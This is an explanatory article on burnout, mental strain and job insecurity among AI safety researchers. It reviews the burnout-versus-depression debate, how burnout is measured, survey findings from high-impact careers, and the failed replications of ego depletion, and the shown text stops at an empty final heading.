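# Burnout and sustained effort among AI safety researchers

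## What burnout, fatigue and effort mean

AI safety researchers do technical or policy research to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Alignment researchers, a group within the field, work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intended. Burnout is a lasting response to chronic stress at work, marked by exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a weaker sense of accomplishment. Many people in AI safety report it, along with guilt and trouble switching off from work. In one small 2026 sample of people from high-impact fields, almost half had considered cutting back or leaving.

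AI safety researchers' ability to keep working matters partly because there are so few of them. By one estimate, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with some 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and other roles. The estimate excludes part-time workers, so it is probably somewhat low. Newcomers are plentiful by comparison, as organisers of research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026. But a new graduate cannot simply take over from someone who has spent years learning which experiments fail and why. Experienced researchers also supervise newcomers, so when one leaves, the field loses some of its capacity to train replacements.

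### Burnout, stress and fatigue

The standard definition of burnout comes from the social psychologist Christina Maslach. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes it as a psychological syndrome, or set of symptoms that occur together, that emerges as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stressors on the job. It has three dimensions. Exhaustion is a loss of energy and a feeling of being worn out. Cynicism is detachment from the job and the people in it. Early researchers called it depersonalisation because they were studying carers who had grown cold towards their clients. Inefficacy is the sense of getting nothing done, or nothing worth doing. Psychologists later reworded the definition and its questionnaire to fit any occupation, so it can apply to researchers who have no clients.

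Maslach and Leiter argue that exhaustion alone is not burnout, since the word would then add nothing to "exhaustion". They cite research that groups workers by their pattern of scores and finds that people high only on exhaustion, whom they call overextended, experience the workplace very differently from people high on all three dimensions of burnout. People high only on cynicism come closer to the full pattern. On this view, a researcher who is worn out after a conference deadline but still believes in the project is overextended, while one who is well rested but has come to see the whole research agenda as pointless may be nearer to burnout.

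The World Health Organization (WHO) uses much the same three dimensions in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11. Its notice *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes the syndrome to chronic workplace stress that a person has not managed successfully, and restricts the term to work. The WHO does not classify burnout as a medical condition, and includes it in a chapter on reasons other than illness why people contact health services. Medical Xpress reported in *'Burn-out' is an 'occupational phenomenon' not disease* (2019) that the WHO had mistakenly announced a day earlier that it was listing burnout for the first time, although the previous edition already included it.

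Stress is the broader term, covering the strain of meeting any demand, in or out of work. It can end when the demand does. For example, a researcher may be under great stress the week before a model's release and feel fine two weeks later. Mental fatigue is a narrower term for the tiredness and reluctance to continue that follow long mental work and normally pass with rest. Burnout differs from both mainly because it lasts longer and comes with a change in attitude. A free weekend should relieve fatigue, but it is unlikely to restore someone's belief that the work is worth doing.

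### The dispute over depression

Depression is much harder to separate from burnout, and researchers have argued about the boundary since the 1970s. The psychologists Renzo Bianchi and Irvin Schonfeld are the most persistent critics of the distinction. *Beliefs about burnout* (2024), their paper, notes that loss of energy and loss of motivation, which other researchers have called the two pillars of burnout, are also central symptoms of depression. Bianchi and Schonfeld suspect that burnout is largely depression described in non-medical terms.

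Bianchi and Schonfeld's best evidence is about which symptoms occur together. If exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy form a syndrome, they should occur with one another more reliably than with symptoms outside it. But Bianchi and Schonfeld cite dozens of studies in which exhaustion correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with the other two parts of burnout. *Burnout or Depression?* reports that Bianchi's group found a correlation of 0.80 between exhaustion and depression across 14 samples totaling 12,417 people. A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. *Is it Time to Consider the "Burnout Syndrome" A Distinct Illness?* describes a study of 5,575 people in which 90% of those the researchers classed as burned out also met the criteria for a provisional diagnosis of depression.

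Maslach and Leiter reply that such figures come from the choice of questionnaires. They examined a study with a correlation of 0.77 and found that its burnout scale measured only fatigue, while five of the nine questions on its depression scale concerned fatigue too. Asking about fatigue on both scales produces a high correlation. The objection has force, though five is a generous count because it includes loss of interest, a defining symptom of depression. Studies with Maslach's own questionnaire tend to find weaker links. *Burnout or Depression?* reports a synthesis by Meier and Kim of 69 studies and 46,191 people, in which the correlation between emotional exhaustion and depression was 0.55. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, which is 30% in this synthesis and 64% in the analysis that found a correlation of 0.80.

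The dispute over the statistics reflects a disagreement about what makes two conditions different. Maslach and Leiter argue that burnout is tied to a person's job, whereas depression can affect every part of life. Bianchi and Schonfeld reply that a condition's origin does not change what it is, just as back pain from work is still back pain. *Revitalising burnout research* (Demerouti and Bakker, 2025) sides with Maslach, but on the basis of symptoms, because changes in appetite, slowed movement and thoughts of death count towards a diagnosis of depression and do not define burnout. *Burnout forever* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2025) responds that if burnout questionnaires leave out suicidal thoughts, an employer who relies on them will miss the workers in most danger.

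Prevalence figures do not show whether burnout and depression are separate conditions either. *Depression-Burnout Overlap in Physicians* (Wurm, Vogel and colleagues, 2016) analysed 5,897 survey replies from Austrian doctors and found at least mild burnout in 50.7%, on the scale it used, and major depression in 10.3%. The gap is weak evidence for two conditions because the two figures cover different ranges of severity. Depression also comes in degrees, as Bianchi and Schonfeld stress, and a diagnosis of major depression covers only the severe end. Severe burnout affected 9.6% of the doctors, close to the 10.3% with major depression. Studies that follow people over time do not settle the question either. Maslach and Leiter cite Finnish research in which burnout and depression each predicted the other later on. That result would fit two linked conditions, or one condition that two imperfect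 questionnaires each partly measure.

De Witte and Schaufeli take a middle position in *New contribution to discussion about burnout*. They distinguish common, mild burnout complaints from a rare clinical burnout, and hold that both differ from depression. Defenders of the concept of burnout disagree about whether doctors should diagnose it. De Witte and Schaufeli favour a diagnosis, as do Demerouti and Bakker, while Leiter and his colleague Day oppose one.

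On balance, the evidence seems to count against a clean separation between burnout and depression, at least for exhaustion, but it doesn't show that cynicism about one's job is a symptom of depression. Bianchi and Schonfeld quote a warning that doctors who think of themselves as burned out rather than depressed tend not to seek individual treatment that could help them. A researcher whose low mood lasts through a holiday, or extends to friends and hobbies, has reason to see a clinician whether or not burnout is a form of depression.

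### Why nobody knows how common burnout is

Most studies measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The version for health and care workers has 22 statements, and people rate how often each one is true of them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The answers produce three separate scores, which are reasonable measures of degree. Reporting the percentage of people who are "burned out" is more problematic, because researchers must decide what score counts.

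*Identification of Surgeon Burnout via a Single-Item Measure* lists cut-offs that many have used: at least 27 out of 54 for emotional exhaustion, at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation, and no more than 33 out of 48 for personal accomplishment. These cut-offs have no clinical basis. They mark off the worst-scoring third of the questionnaire's original sample, so about a third of any similar group will have "high" exhaustion, however healthy or ill the group is. An exhaustion score of 27 corresponds to having these feelings a few times a month. Bianchi and Schonfeld report that the questionnaire's makers came to call the cut-offs a "mistake" and removed them from the latest edition of the manual.

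Researchers also combine the three scores in different ways. In 2018 Rotenstein and colleagues systematically reviewed 182 studies of burnout among practising doctors, covering 109,628 people in 45 countries. They found at least 142 different definitions of burnout or its components. Rates of overall burnout ranged from 0% to 80.5%, and the reviewers abandoned their plan to pool the results into one estimate because the studies were not measuring the same thing. Even within the same survey, of Danish general practitioners, the rate depended on the definition: 2.6% had burnout if it required bad scores on all three of exhaustion, depersonalisation and accomplishment, but 24.1% did if a bad score on either exhaustion or depersonalisation was enough.

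The spread can be even wider. Bianchi and Schonfeld cite a national study of nearly 7,000 American surgical trainees in which the burnout rate ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition. They also cite a Gallup survey that put burnout at up to 76% of the American workforce, whereas *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts it at 4–7% of working people. Bianchi and Schonfeld write that "nobody knows" how widespread burnout is. That seems right, though it doesn't mean burnout is rare or trivial. Researchers can still make comparisons, such as following the same team from year to year, if they use the same questionnaire and the same rule for counting burnout throughout.

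Many surveys measure burnout with one question instead of a long questionnaire. A common version, which *Identification of Surgeon Burnout via a Single-Item Measure* reproduces, asks people to rate their burnout "based on your definition of burnout" and offers five answers: enjoying work with no symptoms, occasional stress without feeling burned out, "definitely burning out", symptoms that will not go away, and complete burnout. Researchers usually count any of the last three answers as burnout.

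A single question about burnout works fairly well as a rough guide to exhaustion. *Can a single question effectively screen for burnout*, a study of Australian cancer care workers, found that 28.2% were burned out according to the single question and 32% had high exhaustion on Maslach's scale. The two scores correlated at 0.68. The burnout rate depends heavily on the cut-off, and would have been 7.5% if only the last two answer options had counted.

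Even when totals are similar, a single question can also misclassify individuals. *Prevalence of burnout and its determinants among Indonesian nurses* cites one study in which the single question identified 83.2% of the people with high emotional exhaustion and correctly ruled out 87.4% of the rest. A second study, of a Japanese version, found 53.8% and 88.2% for burnout. Suppose the longer questionnaire classifies 30 people in a group of 100 as burned out. With the first pair of figures, the single question would identify 25 of them and wrongly include 9 others. With the second pair, it would identify 16, missing nearly half, and wrongly include 8 others.

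A yes-or-no question ("Are you burned out?") is cruder still. It doesn't record severity, and respondents must each decide what burnout means and how bad it has to be to count, so one person will say yes after a bad month and another only when unable to work. It also doesn't separate tiredness from cynicism, which may call for different remedies. The answers are still useful, since someone who says yes is reporting some kind of distress. But an organisation should not compare its percentage of yeses with a rate from Maslach's questionnaire to conclude that its staff are better or worse off than doctors.

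### Self-control, mental effort and the size of an effect

Burnout builds up over months or years, but much of the research on what makes mental work hard to sustain is about self-control and mental effort over minutes or hours. Self-control is overriding an impulse, habit or feeling to pursue a chosen aim, as when a researcher ignores their phone to finish checking a proof. Mental effort is deliberately applying attention and thought to a task, beyond what habit can handle. Effort is different from difficulty, because someone who gives up on a very hard problem at once makes little effort, while a dull, easy task may take a lot of effort if the person would rather be elsewhere.

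Experiments on these subjects usually compare two groups, for example people who have just done a demanding task and people who have done an easy one. Psychologists often express the result as an effect size called d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

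If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group averages 3.3 points more than the other, d is 3.3 divided by 10, or 0.33. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different tests.

A more intuitive way to read d is as the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the gap between two such people averages d standard deviations. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 in the same units, because both people's scores vary. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. No difference between the groups gives 50%. A d of 0.06 gives about 52%, which is too small a difference to notice in daily life. A d of 0.33 gives about 59%, which is a real tendency with a great many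 exceptions.

Small effects can also easily arise by chance, or from trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked. In a preregistered multilab replication, many laboratories run the same experiment and register a shared plan, including the analysis, before they collect any data. The large combined sample allows a precise estimate of even a small effect, and readers can check the registered plan to see whether anyone changed the analysis after seeing the results.

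## What surveys show about strain among AI safety researchers

The most complete figures on strain in and around AI safety come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran in 2026. Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, which makes online psychology tools, discussed the results in an interview recorded that June for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. The team asked people in such careers whether the work was psychologically hard on them, in what ways and how badly, and what had helped. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Rodriguez, the episode's host, put the sample at about 80. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old and had spent less than ten years in their field.

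### Common strain, few clinical disorders

The median respondent chose six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the private fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry about the work at 54%. Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), or fear of their own or other people's death (22%). Just over half (52%) said such difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

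Very few respondents, though, appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg explained that people can struggle a good deal without showing the patterns that define those two disorders. That seems right, since two respondents described habits that could damage a career without amounting to a clinical disorder. One wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", and the other described swinging between frantic work and procrastinating while deeply burnt out.

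The work also helped some people. A couple of respondents complained that they could not report an improvement in their mental health, because the answers to one question ranged only from no difficulty to a lot of difficulty. Others said their anxiety had fallen once they started doing something about the problem that worried them.

The percentages probably overstate how common these difficulties are. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open link on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in these careers, and announced that the survey was about psychological challenges, which gave people who have them more reason to respond. Some of the most exhausted people may have skipped it, but the short version took only five minutes, so that effect is probably smaller. The notice also invited people who had left high-impact work, which may have raised the share who had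 considered leaving.

AI safety researchers were only part of the sample. The notice also listed climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety, and the headline percentages combine everyone. There is no strong reason to expect these groups to have the same difficulties at the same rates. Someone who studies language models mostly sees code and text, for example, rather than the suffering that a factory farm investigator sees directly.

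Even if the 80 respondents were a random sample, a result of 45% would be compatible with a true figure from about 34% to 56%. The rates for imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety are within six points of one another, so their order could easily change in a second survey.

The 59% figure for burnout is especially hard to interpret. Respondents ticked "burnout" on a list, and Greenberg noted that the word can mean lost motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another. Because a tick amounts to a yes-or-no answer, the figure isn't comparable with rates from Maslach's questionnaire. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether respondents are worse off than other ambitious people their age.

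An earlier survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), compared about 125 alignment researchers with the general population on personality rather than burnout. The survey recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field discuss their work. The researchers scored significantly higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly. They also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion.

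Some of the strain may therefore predate the job, since a field concerned with catastrophe could well attract people who worry easily. But most respondents were under 30, and neuroticism tends to decline with age, so youth may explain part of the gap. They were also already in the field, so the work could have made them more anxious.

### Extinction risk or an ordinary research career

People in the field disagree about what causes the strain. Some blame the subject matter. In a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the leaders and thinkers who responded gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future before 2100. Someone who believes that, and thinks their own work could change it, has reasons for fear and guilt that an accountant does not have. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients live in a constant state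 of emergency. People who blame the subject matter tend to want support designed for the field, from therapists who understand AI risk.

Sceptics think AI safety has reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, perfectionism, uncertain careers and competition for status. They are suspicious of the grander explanation because it is more flattering. The 80,000 Hours interview offers some support for the point about status. Greenberg worried that people compete over who can work themselves hardest, and the host said the urge to work more comes partly from wanting colleagues and a manager to admire you. If the sceptics are right, the field can use remedies that universities and other employers have already tried. Their opponents reply that academia has known about its own mental health problems for decades and has not solved them.

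The sceptics' main evidence compares Greenberg's percentages with figures for PhD students and postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. Some of the academic figures come from two surveys by the journal *Nature*, one of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and another of about 7,600 postdocs. Others come from smaller studies of 302 PhD students in Australia and 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin. The rates of clinical symptoms come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Its estimate for anxiety is based on nine studies covering 15,626 PhD students.

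| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of *Nature*'s PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | No |
| Imposter feelings | 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% of the Australian students had frequent imposter thoughts | No |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry about work | 17% had clinically significant symptoms in the meta-analysis | No |
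| Depression | 29% reported depression or hopelessness | 24% had clinically significant symptoms in the meta-analysis | No |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of the Berlin researchers were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic | No |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of *Nature*'s postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | Nearly |

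The figures in most of these pairs measure different things. *Nature*'s PhD students ranked their concerns, which even satisfied students can do, so the 78% does not mean that 78% of them had trouble switching off. Worrying about one's work is also much milder than scoring above a clinical threshold for anxiety, so 54% against 17% does not show that people in high-impact work are three times as anxious as PhD students. Academic estimates also vary a good deal, since 39.3% of *Nature*'s postdocs reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder.

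The figures on leaving are the most comparable, because both surveys tied the question to psychological difficulties. Greenberg's question also included people who had thought only of cutting back, which should have raised the percentage, yet the result is six points lower than the postdocs'. That gap is well within the margin of error. The comparison therefore gives no sign that people in high-impact work are more likely than postdocs to think about quitting, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

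Rates of clinical symptoms would make a better comparison. Greenberg's "very few" suggests a lower rate than the 17% and 24% among PhD students, which would be evidence against the idea that this work is unusually harmful. But "clinically significant symptoms" can be milder than a probable disorder, so the PhD figures may include many people whom Greenberg's team would not have counted.

Even if AI safety researchers and academics were equally strained, the causes could differ. Some defenders of the special-burden view argue that equal strain would actually support their position. They attribute strain in academia to poor pay, insecure jobs and too many PhDs for the available posts. Since AI safety is comparatively well funded, they argue, equal strain there must have some other cause, most obviously the prospect of catastrophe. This argument assumes that AI safety careers are more secure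 than academic ones, which is doubtful for newcomers.

### How secure AI safety careers are

The field trains far more researchers than it used to. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows for 2026 across about 20 fellowships. They expected programmes for other roles, such as communications or founding organisations, to produce about 300 more.

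The first number is a yearly count of fellowship places, while the estimated 1,100 full-time workers in the field are the people employed at one time, so comparing the two does not show that two newcomers compete for every job. Many fellowships are also short or part-time, and one person can take several. Of 647 people profiled from nine later-stage fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. The 11.1% figure is probably too low, because some of the people were still on their first fellowship.

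Recruitment is more direct evidence of competition. Kairos and Constellation report, from their own experience and that of organisations they know, that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for programme managers and other non-research staff often attract between zero and five qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people apply. The contrast is large, but calls for some caution because both organisations were promoting a new programme for non-research staff.

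The most useful data on what happens to individuals come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In 2024, 36 of its fellows stayed on for a four-month extension. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered questions. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job. MATS gives the share at safety organisations as 6% (one person) in one passage and the share at established organisations as about 17% (three people) in another. It found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) and did so. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on its own career preparation and partly on there being too few safety positions for the number of interested researchers.

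At the end of the same extension, 16 fellows described their main uncertainties. At least 60% were concerned about competition for a limited number of jobs, and between 30% and 50% mentioned funding and stability. Work–life balance came up less often. This fits the labour-market explanation, but the survey was about career plans, so people will mostly have mentioned career problems.

A larger survey suggests that many people who stay in the field work without an employer. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 responded, 46% of those it could have reached. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on ways to control AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found living on short-term grants too stressful.

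More recently, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That is very close to the combined 78% for the two groups in the 2024 survey, so it may well include independent researchers on temporary grants, who work in the field without a secure job.

Conditions at MATS have since improved. Fellows who wanted the 2024 extension had to find outside funding, but by 2026 MATS was paying for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of fellows took it. Pay is less of a problem than the length of funding. The autumn 2026 fellowship offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS, but it lasts ten weeks, while postdoc funding usually lasts years.

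The sceptics seem to be right that newcomers to AI safety face the same insecurity and repeated selection as academics, though not the same low pay. Senior staff at well-funded organisations are probably in a different position. But the sceptics lack evidence that insecurity causes the strain. MATS did not measure burnout, and Greenberg's headline figures do not separate people on short contracts from people with permanent jobs.

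The special-burden view has a similar gap. Fear of death ranked below every other difficulty mentioned above on Greenberg's list, and only about 9% of people brought it up in their own words when asked what they found hard. One might expect it to rank higher if dread of extinction were directly causing the strain. This is weak evidence against the view, since the sample included people who work on farm animals or global health and have no special reason to fear for their own lives. High stakes can also harm people who rarely think about dying, through guilt and overwork.

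The two causes may also make each other worse. Losing a grant is painful in any career, but more so for someone who believes the work might help prevent a catastrophe. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within a few years may turn down a four-year PhD as too slow, even though it offers steadier funding than a series of grants. The stakes would be hard to remove as a source of strain, because the belief that the work matters also draws many people into the field and keeps them going.

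### What data would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to give AI safety researchers and a comparison group the same standard questionnaires for burnout, depression and anxiety. Doctoral students in machine learning would be a good match for junior researchers on age, training and job insecurity, though presumably fewer of them believe that their field could end in disaster. For senior staff, the natural comparison is with colleagues at the same AI companies who work on making models more capable, since their pay, hours and contracts are similar. If safety researchers were more strained in both comparisons, after allowing for differences in neuroticism, ordinary working conditions would be unlikely to explain the whole difference.

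A survey should also record how many months of funding each AI safety researcher has left and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the labour-market explanation is right, strain should fall as funding lengthens, whatever the person believes about AI. If the special-burden explanation is right, permanent staff who think a catastrophe is likely should remain strained. A single survey could still mislead, because pessimism about AI can lower people's mood and low mood can make them more pessimistic about AI. Following the same people for a year or two would help show which changes first.

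Programme managers and operations staff hear the same forecasts about AI as researchers do, but have far fewer qualified rivals for their jobs. If they were just as strained, competition for jobs would look like a poor explanation for the researchers' strain. However, they might be strained for a different reason, because organisations that can't fill these roles may overload the staff they have.

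Grant decisions come closest to an experiment. Funders could compare strain among applicants who narrowly won a renewal and applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and in their beliefs about AI, and differ mainly in whether they have an income for the next year. Any later difference in strain would be good evidence of the effect of income insecurity, though it would not measure the effect of extinction risk.

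All of this needs more respondents than an open link is likely to attract. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% in one group and 55% in another, a survey needs about 390 people in each. That is more than a third of the estimated full-time workforce, so employers and fellowships would have to agree on one questionnaire and ask everyone to answer it. Fellowships could start by surveying their applicants, before the work has affected them, and then follow both those they accept and those they turn down.

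## Ego depletion: willpower as a limited resource

For almost twenty years, the leading explanation for lapses of self-control was that willpower runs low with use. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister developed this theory, the strength model, with students and colleagues in the 1990s. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he traces it to a pattern in other people's studies. Navy personnel who watched sonar screens for enemy submarines could not stay attentive indefinitely, even though their lives might depend on it. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

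According to the limited-resource model, every act of self-control draws on the same supply, whether a person is holding back an angry reply, refusing a cake or concentrating on a dull page. Each act temporarily reduces that supply, so the next one tends to go worse even if the two are unrelated. This drop in self-control is called ego depletion. If the model is right, a researcher who has stayed patient through a difficult meeting will have less self-control for debugging code afterwards.

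### The two-task experiment

Researchers test the model by giving people two tasks in a row. They randomly assign each person to a version of the first task that demands self-control or one that demands little. Everyone then does the same second task, which also needs self-control but looks unrelated to the first. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the group that had the harder version does worse on the second task, the first task is the likely cause.

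The best-known example comes from a 1998 paper by Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice. They asked 67 students to skip a meal and come to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate chip cookies. A pile of cookies and chocolates and a bowl of radishes sat on the table. The experimenter said the study was about taste, told some students to eat only radishes and others to eat only the chocolate food, and left them alone for about five minutes. The radish eaters had to resist the cookies, and all of them did. A third group saw no food and went straight to the next stage.

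All the students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the researchers measured how long each student kept trying. The radish group gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, according to Baumeister's lecture slides. The chocolate group lasted about 19 minutes and the group without food about 21. The researchers concluded that resisting the cookies had used up something the students needed for the puzzles.

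The gap is very large for five minutes of resisting cookies, and with only about 22 people in each group, the estimate was very imprecise. The students could also have stopped for other reasons, such as annoyance at having to eat radishes beside a plate of cookies, or a feeling that they had already done enough for the experimenter. But the design was cheap to run and easy to adapt, and hundreds of studies followed.

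### Glucose, and a resource that people save

Baumeister's group at first used words like "strength" and "energy" as metaphors. In 2007 Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that the resource was literally glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. They reported that self-control tasks lowered blood glucose, and that a sugary drink restored performance while an artificially sweetened one did not.

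A short self-control task is unlikely to use enough energy to lower blood glucose noticeably. The brain uses roughly a quarter of a kilocalorie a minute. If a five-minute task raised that by a tenth, which is a generous estimate, it would use about 0.13 extra kilocalories, the energy in 0.03 grams of sugar. A healthy adult's blood holds more than a hundred times that much sugar. Other laboratories also did not consistently find a fall in blood glucose. Baumeister's group came to accept this, but still held that sugar could counteract depletion.

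Experiments with sugar suggested that it does not help self-control by supplying fuel. Molden and colleagues reported in 2012 that people did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution, which supplies almost no energy but may signal a coming reward. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes another group's finding that sugary drinks helped only people who believed willpower was limited. Both findings come from the same kind of short two-task experiment as the glucose hypothesis, so they are not very secure. But the hypothesis also made a clear physical prediction, that self-control should measurably lower blood sugar, and that prediction failed.

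The idea that willpower runs out also failed to explain why people who should have been depleted performed well when offered a good enough incentive. Baumeister therefore revised the theory, proposing that people who have exerted self-control hold back effort to conserve what remains, much as a tired runner slows down long before collapsing. He adds that those who still perform well for a reward are even more depleted afterwards.

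The revision fits the results on incentives, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because someone who holds back effort to save a resource looks the same from outside as someone who has become less willing to try. The opportunity-cost account, for example, explains the same behaviour by the value of other things the person could be doing, without assuming a limited resource.

### Unpublished studies and the 2010 estimate

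In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined 198 comparisons from 83 published studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62. With an effect of that size, a random person who had done the easy first task would outperform one who had done the hard first task about 67% of the time. Hagger's team calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to cancel the result, and thought it very unlikely that so many existed.

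Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, were less confident in the model. They had accepted it and used it in their own work, but could not produce the basic effect in their laboratory. They consulted the 2010 meta-analysis to design a better experiment, but concluded that it had not properly accounted for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results.

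Publication bias can produce a large average effect even when the true effect is zero. The standard error of a study's d measures how far chance is likely to move the result, and it is roughly 2/√N for two equal groups with N people in total. A study of 40 people has a standard error of about 0.32, so its result is usually statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.63. A study of 400 people has a standard error of 0.10 and needs a d of only about 0.2. If journals print only significant results, the small studies they print will therefore report large effects.

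Carter and McCullough's main correction uses this pattern. It plots each study's d against its standard error (SE) and fits a straight line, giving precise studies more weight:

expected d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

The slope, b₁, measures how much larger the effects are in less precise studies. The intercept, b₀, estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study, which would have a standard error of zero. For the 198 comparisons, Carter and McCullough found very strong signs of publication bias and a corrected effect indistinguishable from zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* notes that the estimate fell slightly below zero.

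Carter and McCullough acknowledge that the straight-line version of the method tends to correct too much when a real effect exists, and they recommend switching to a version that corrects less if the first one detects an effect. Small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using more demanding tasks. So the analysis showed that the published average was untrustworthy, but could not establish that the true effect was zero.

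A second meta-analysis, by Carter and colleagues in 2015, added unpublished studies and left out unusual tasks. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, it found a reliable effect only on standardised test performance. Defenders of the strength model objected that the analysis covered only a small part of the literature. By then, more arguments over old studies were clearly unlikely to settle the question.

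### The large replications

Multilab replications largely avoid publication bias, because the laboratories commit in advance to publishing whatever they find. Hagger and colleagues published the first large one on ego depletion in 2016. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues) and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues) followed in 2021. Dang, Xiao and colleagues then tried a much longer first task in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025).

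| Replication | Sample | Length of the first task | Effect on the second task (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues (2016) | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | Under 10 minutes | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues (2021) | 12 laboratories, 1,775 people | Under 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues (2021) | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 5 to 15 minutes | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues (2025) | 14 samples, 2,078 people | 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

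In the 2016 study, people watched words appear on a screen and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". The depletion group had a harder rule and had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel. Everyone then did a task with misleading cues. The 95% confidence interval for the depletion effect, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.07 to 0.15. The organisers were not trying to debunk the theory. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) points out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect.

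In Dang's 2021 study, people first named the ink colour of words. For the depletion group, most words spelled a different colour from their ink, such as "BLUE" in red, so people had to suppress the habit of reading. For the control group, word and ink always matched. In the second task, a sign flashed on one side of the screen and then a letter appeared briefly on the other, so people had to resist looking at the flash. The depletion group made slightly more errors and responded slightly more slowly, each with d = 0.10, and the intervals only just excluded zero.

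After Dang and colleagues excluded 340 people whose answers were close to guesswork, the effect on speed rose to 0.16, while the effect on errors stayed at 0.10. They had not preregistered this exclusion, so 0.10 is the better figure. Dang's earlier experiment with the same two tasks had found an effect of 0.48, almost five times as large.

The Vohs study is the hardest for the theory's supporters to dismiss, because they helped design it. Kathleen Vohs had worked on the strength model with Baumeister for years, and specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks. Twenty laboratories had people cross out every "e" on a page to build up a habit, then gave the depletion group a more complicated rule for a second page. They then measured how long people persisted at tracing figures, some of them impossible, as in the radish experiment. The other 16 laboratories had people write a story about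 a recent trip, and barred the depletion group from using the letters A and N. They then asked both groups questions that call for a sensible guess, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

On the measure closest to the one from 1998, the depletion group gave up after nearly 17 minutes, about 27 seconds sooner than the other group. The gap in 1998 was more than ten minutes. The number of attempts hardly differed between the groups, and there was no effect on the guessing questions (d = 0.01).

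Vohs and colleagues also compared two hypotheses, that the effect was zero and that it was around 0.30. Their data were about four times as likely if the effect was zero. Following their registered rules, they excluded 30% of participants, many more than they had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but they had not planned that analysis and treated it with caution. In *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, Vadillo and colleagues found no depletion in data from Many Labs 3, a separate replication project.

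None of these studies can rule out an effect of d = 0.05 or 0.10 after a few minutes of self-control, but an effect that small would matter little in practice. A study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, and most of the older studies were far smaller.

### Did the failed studies deplete anyone?

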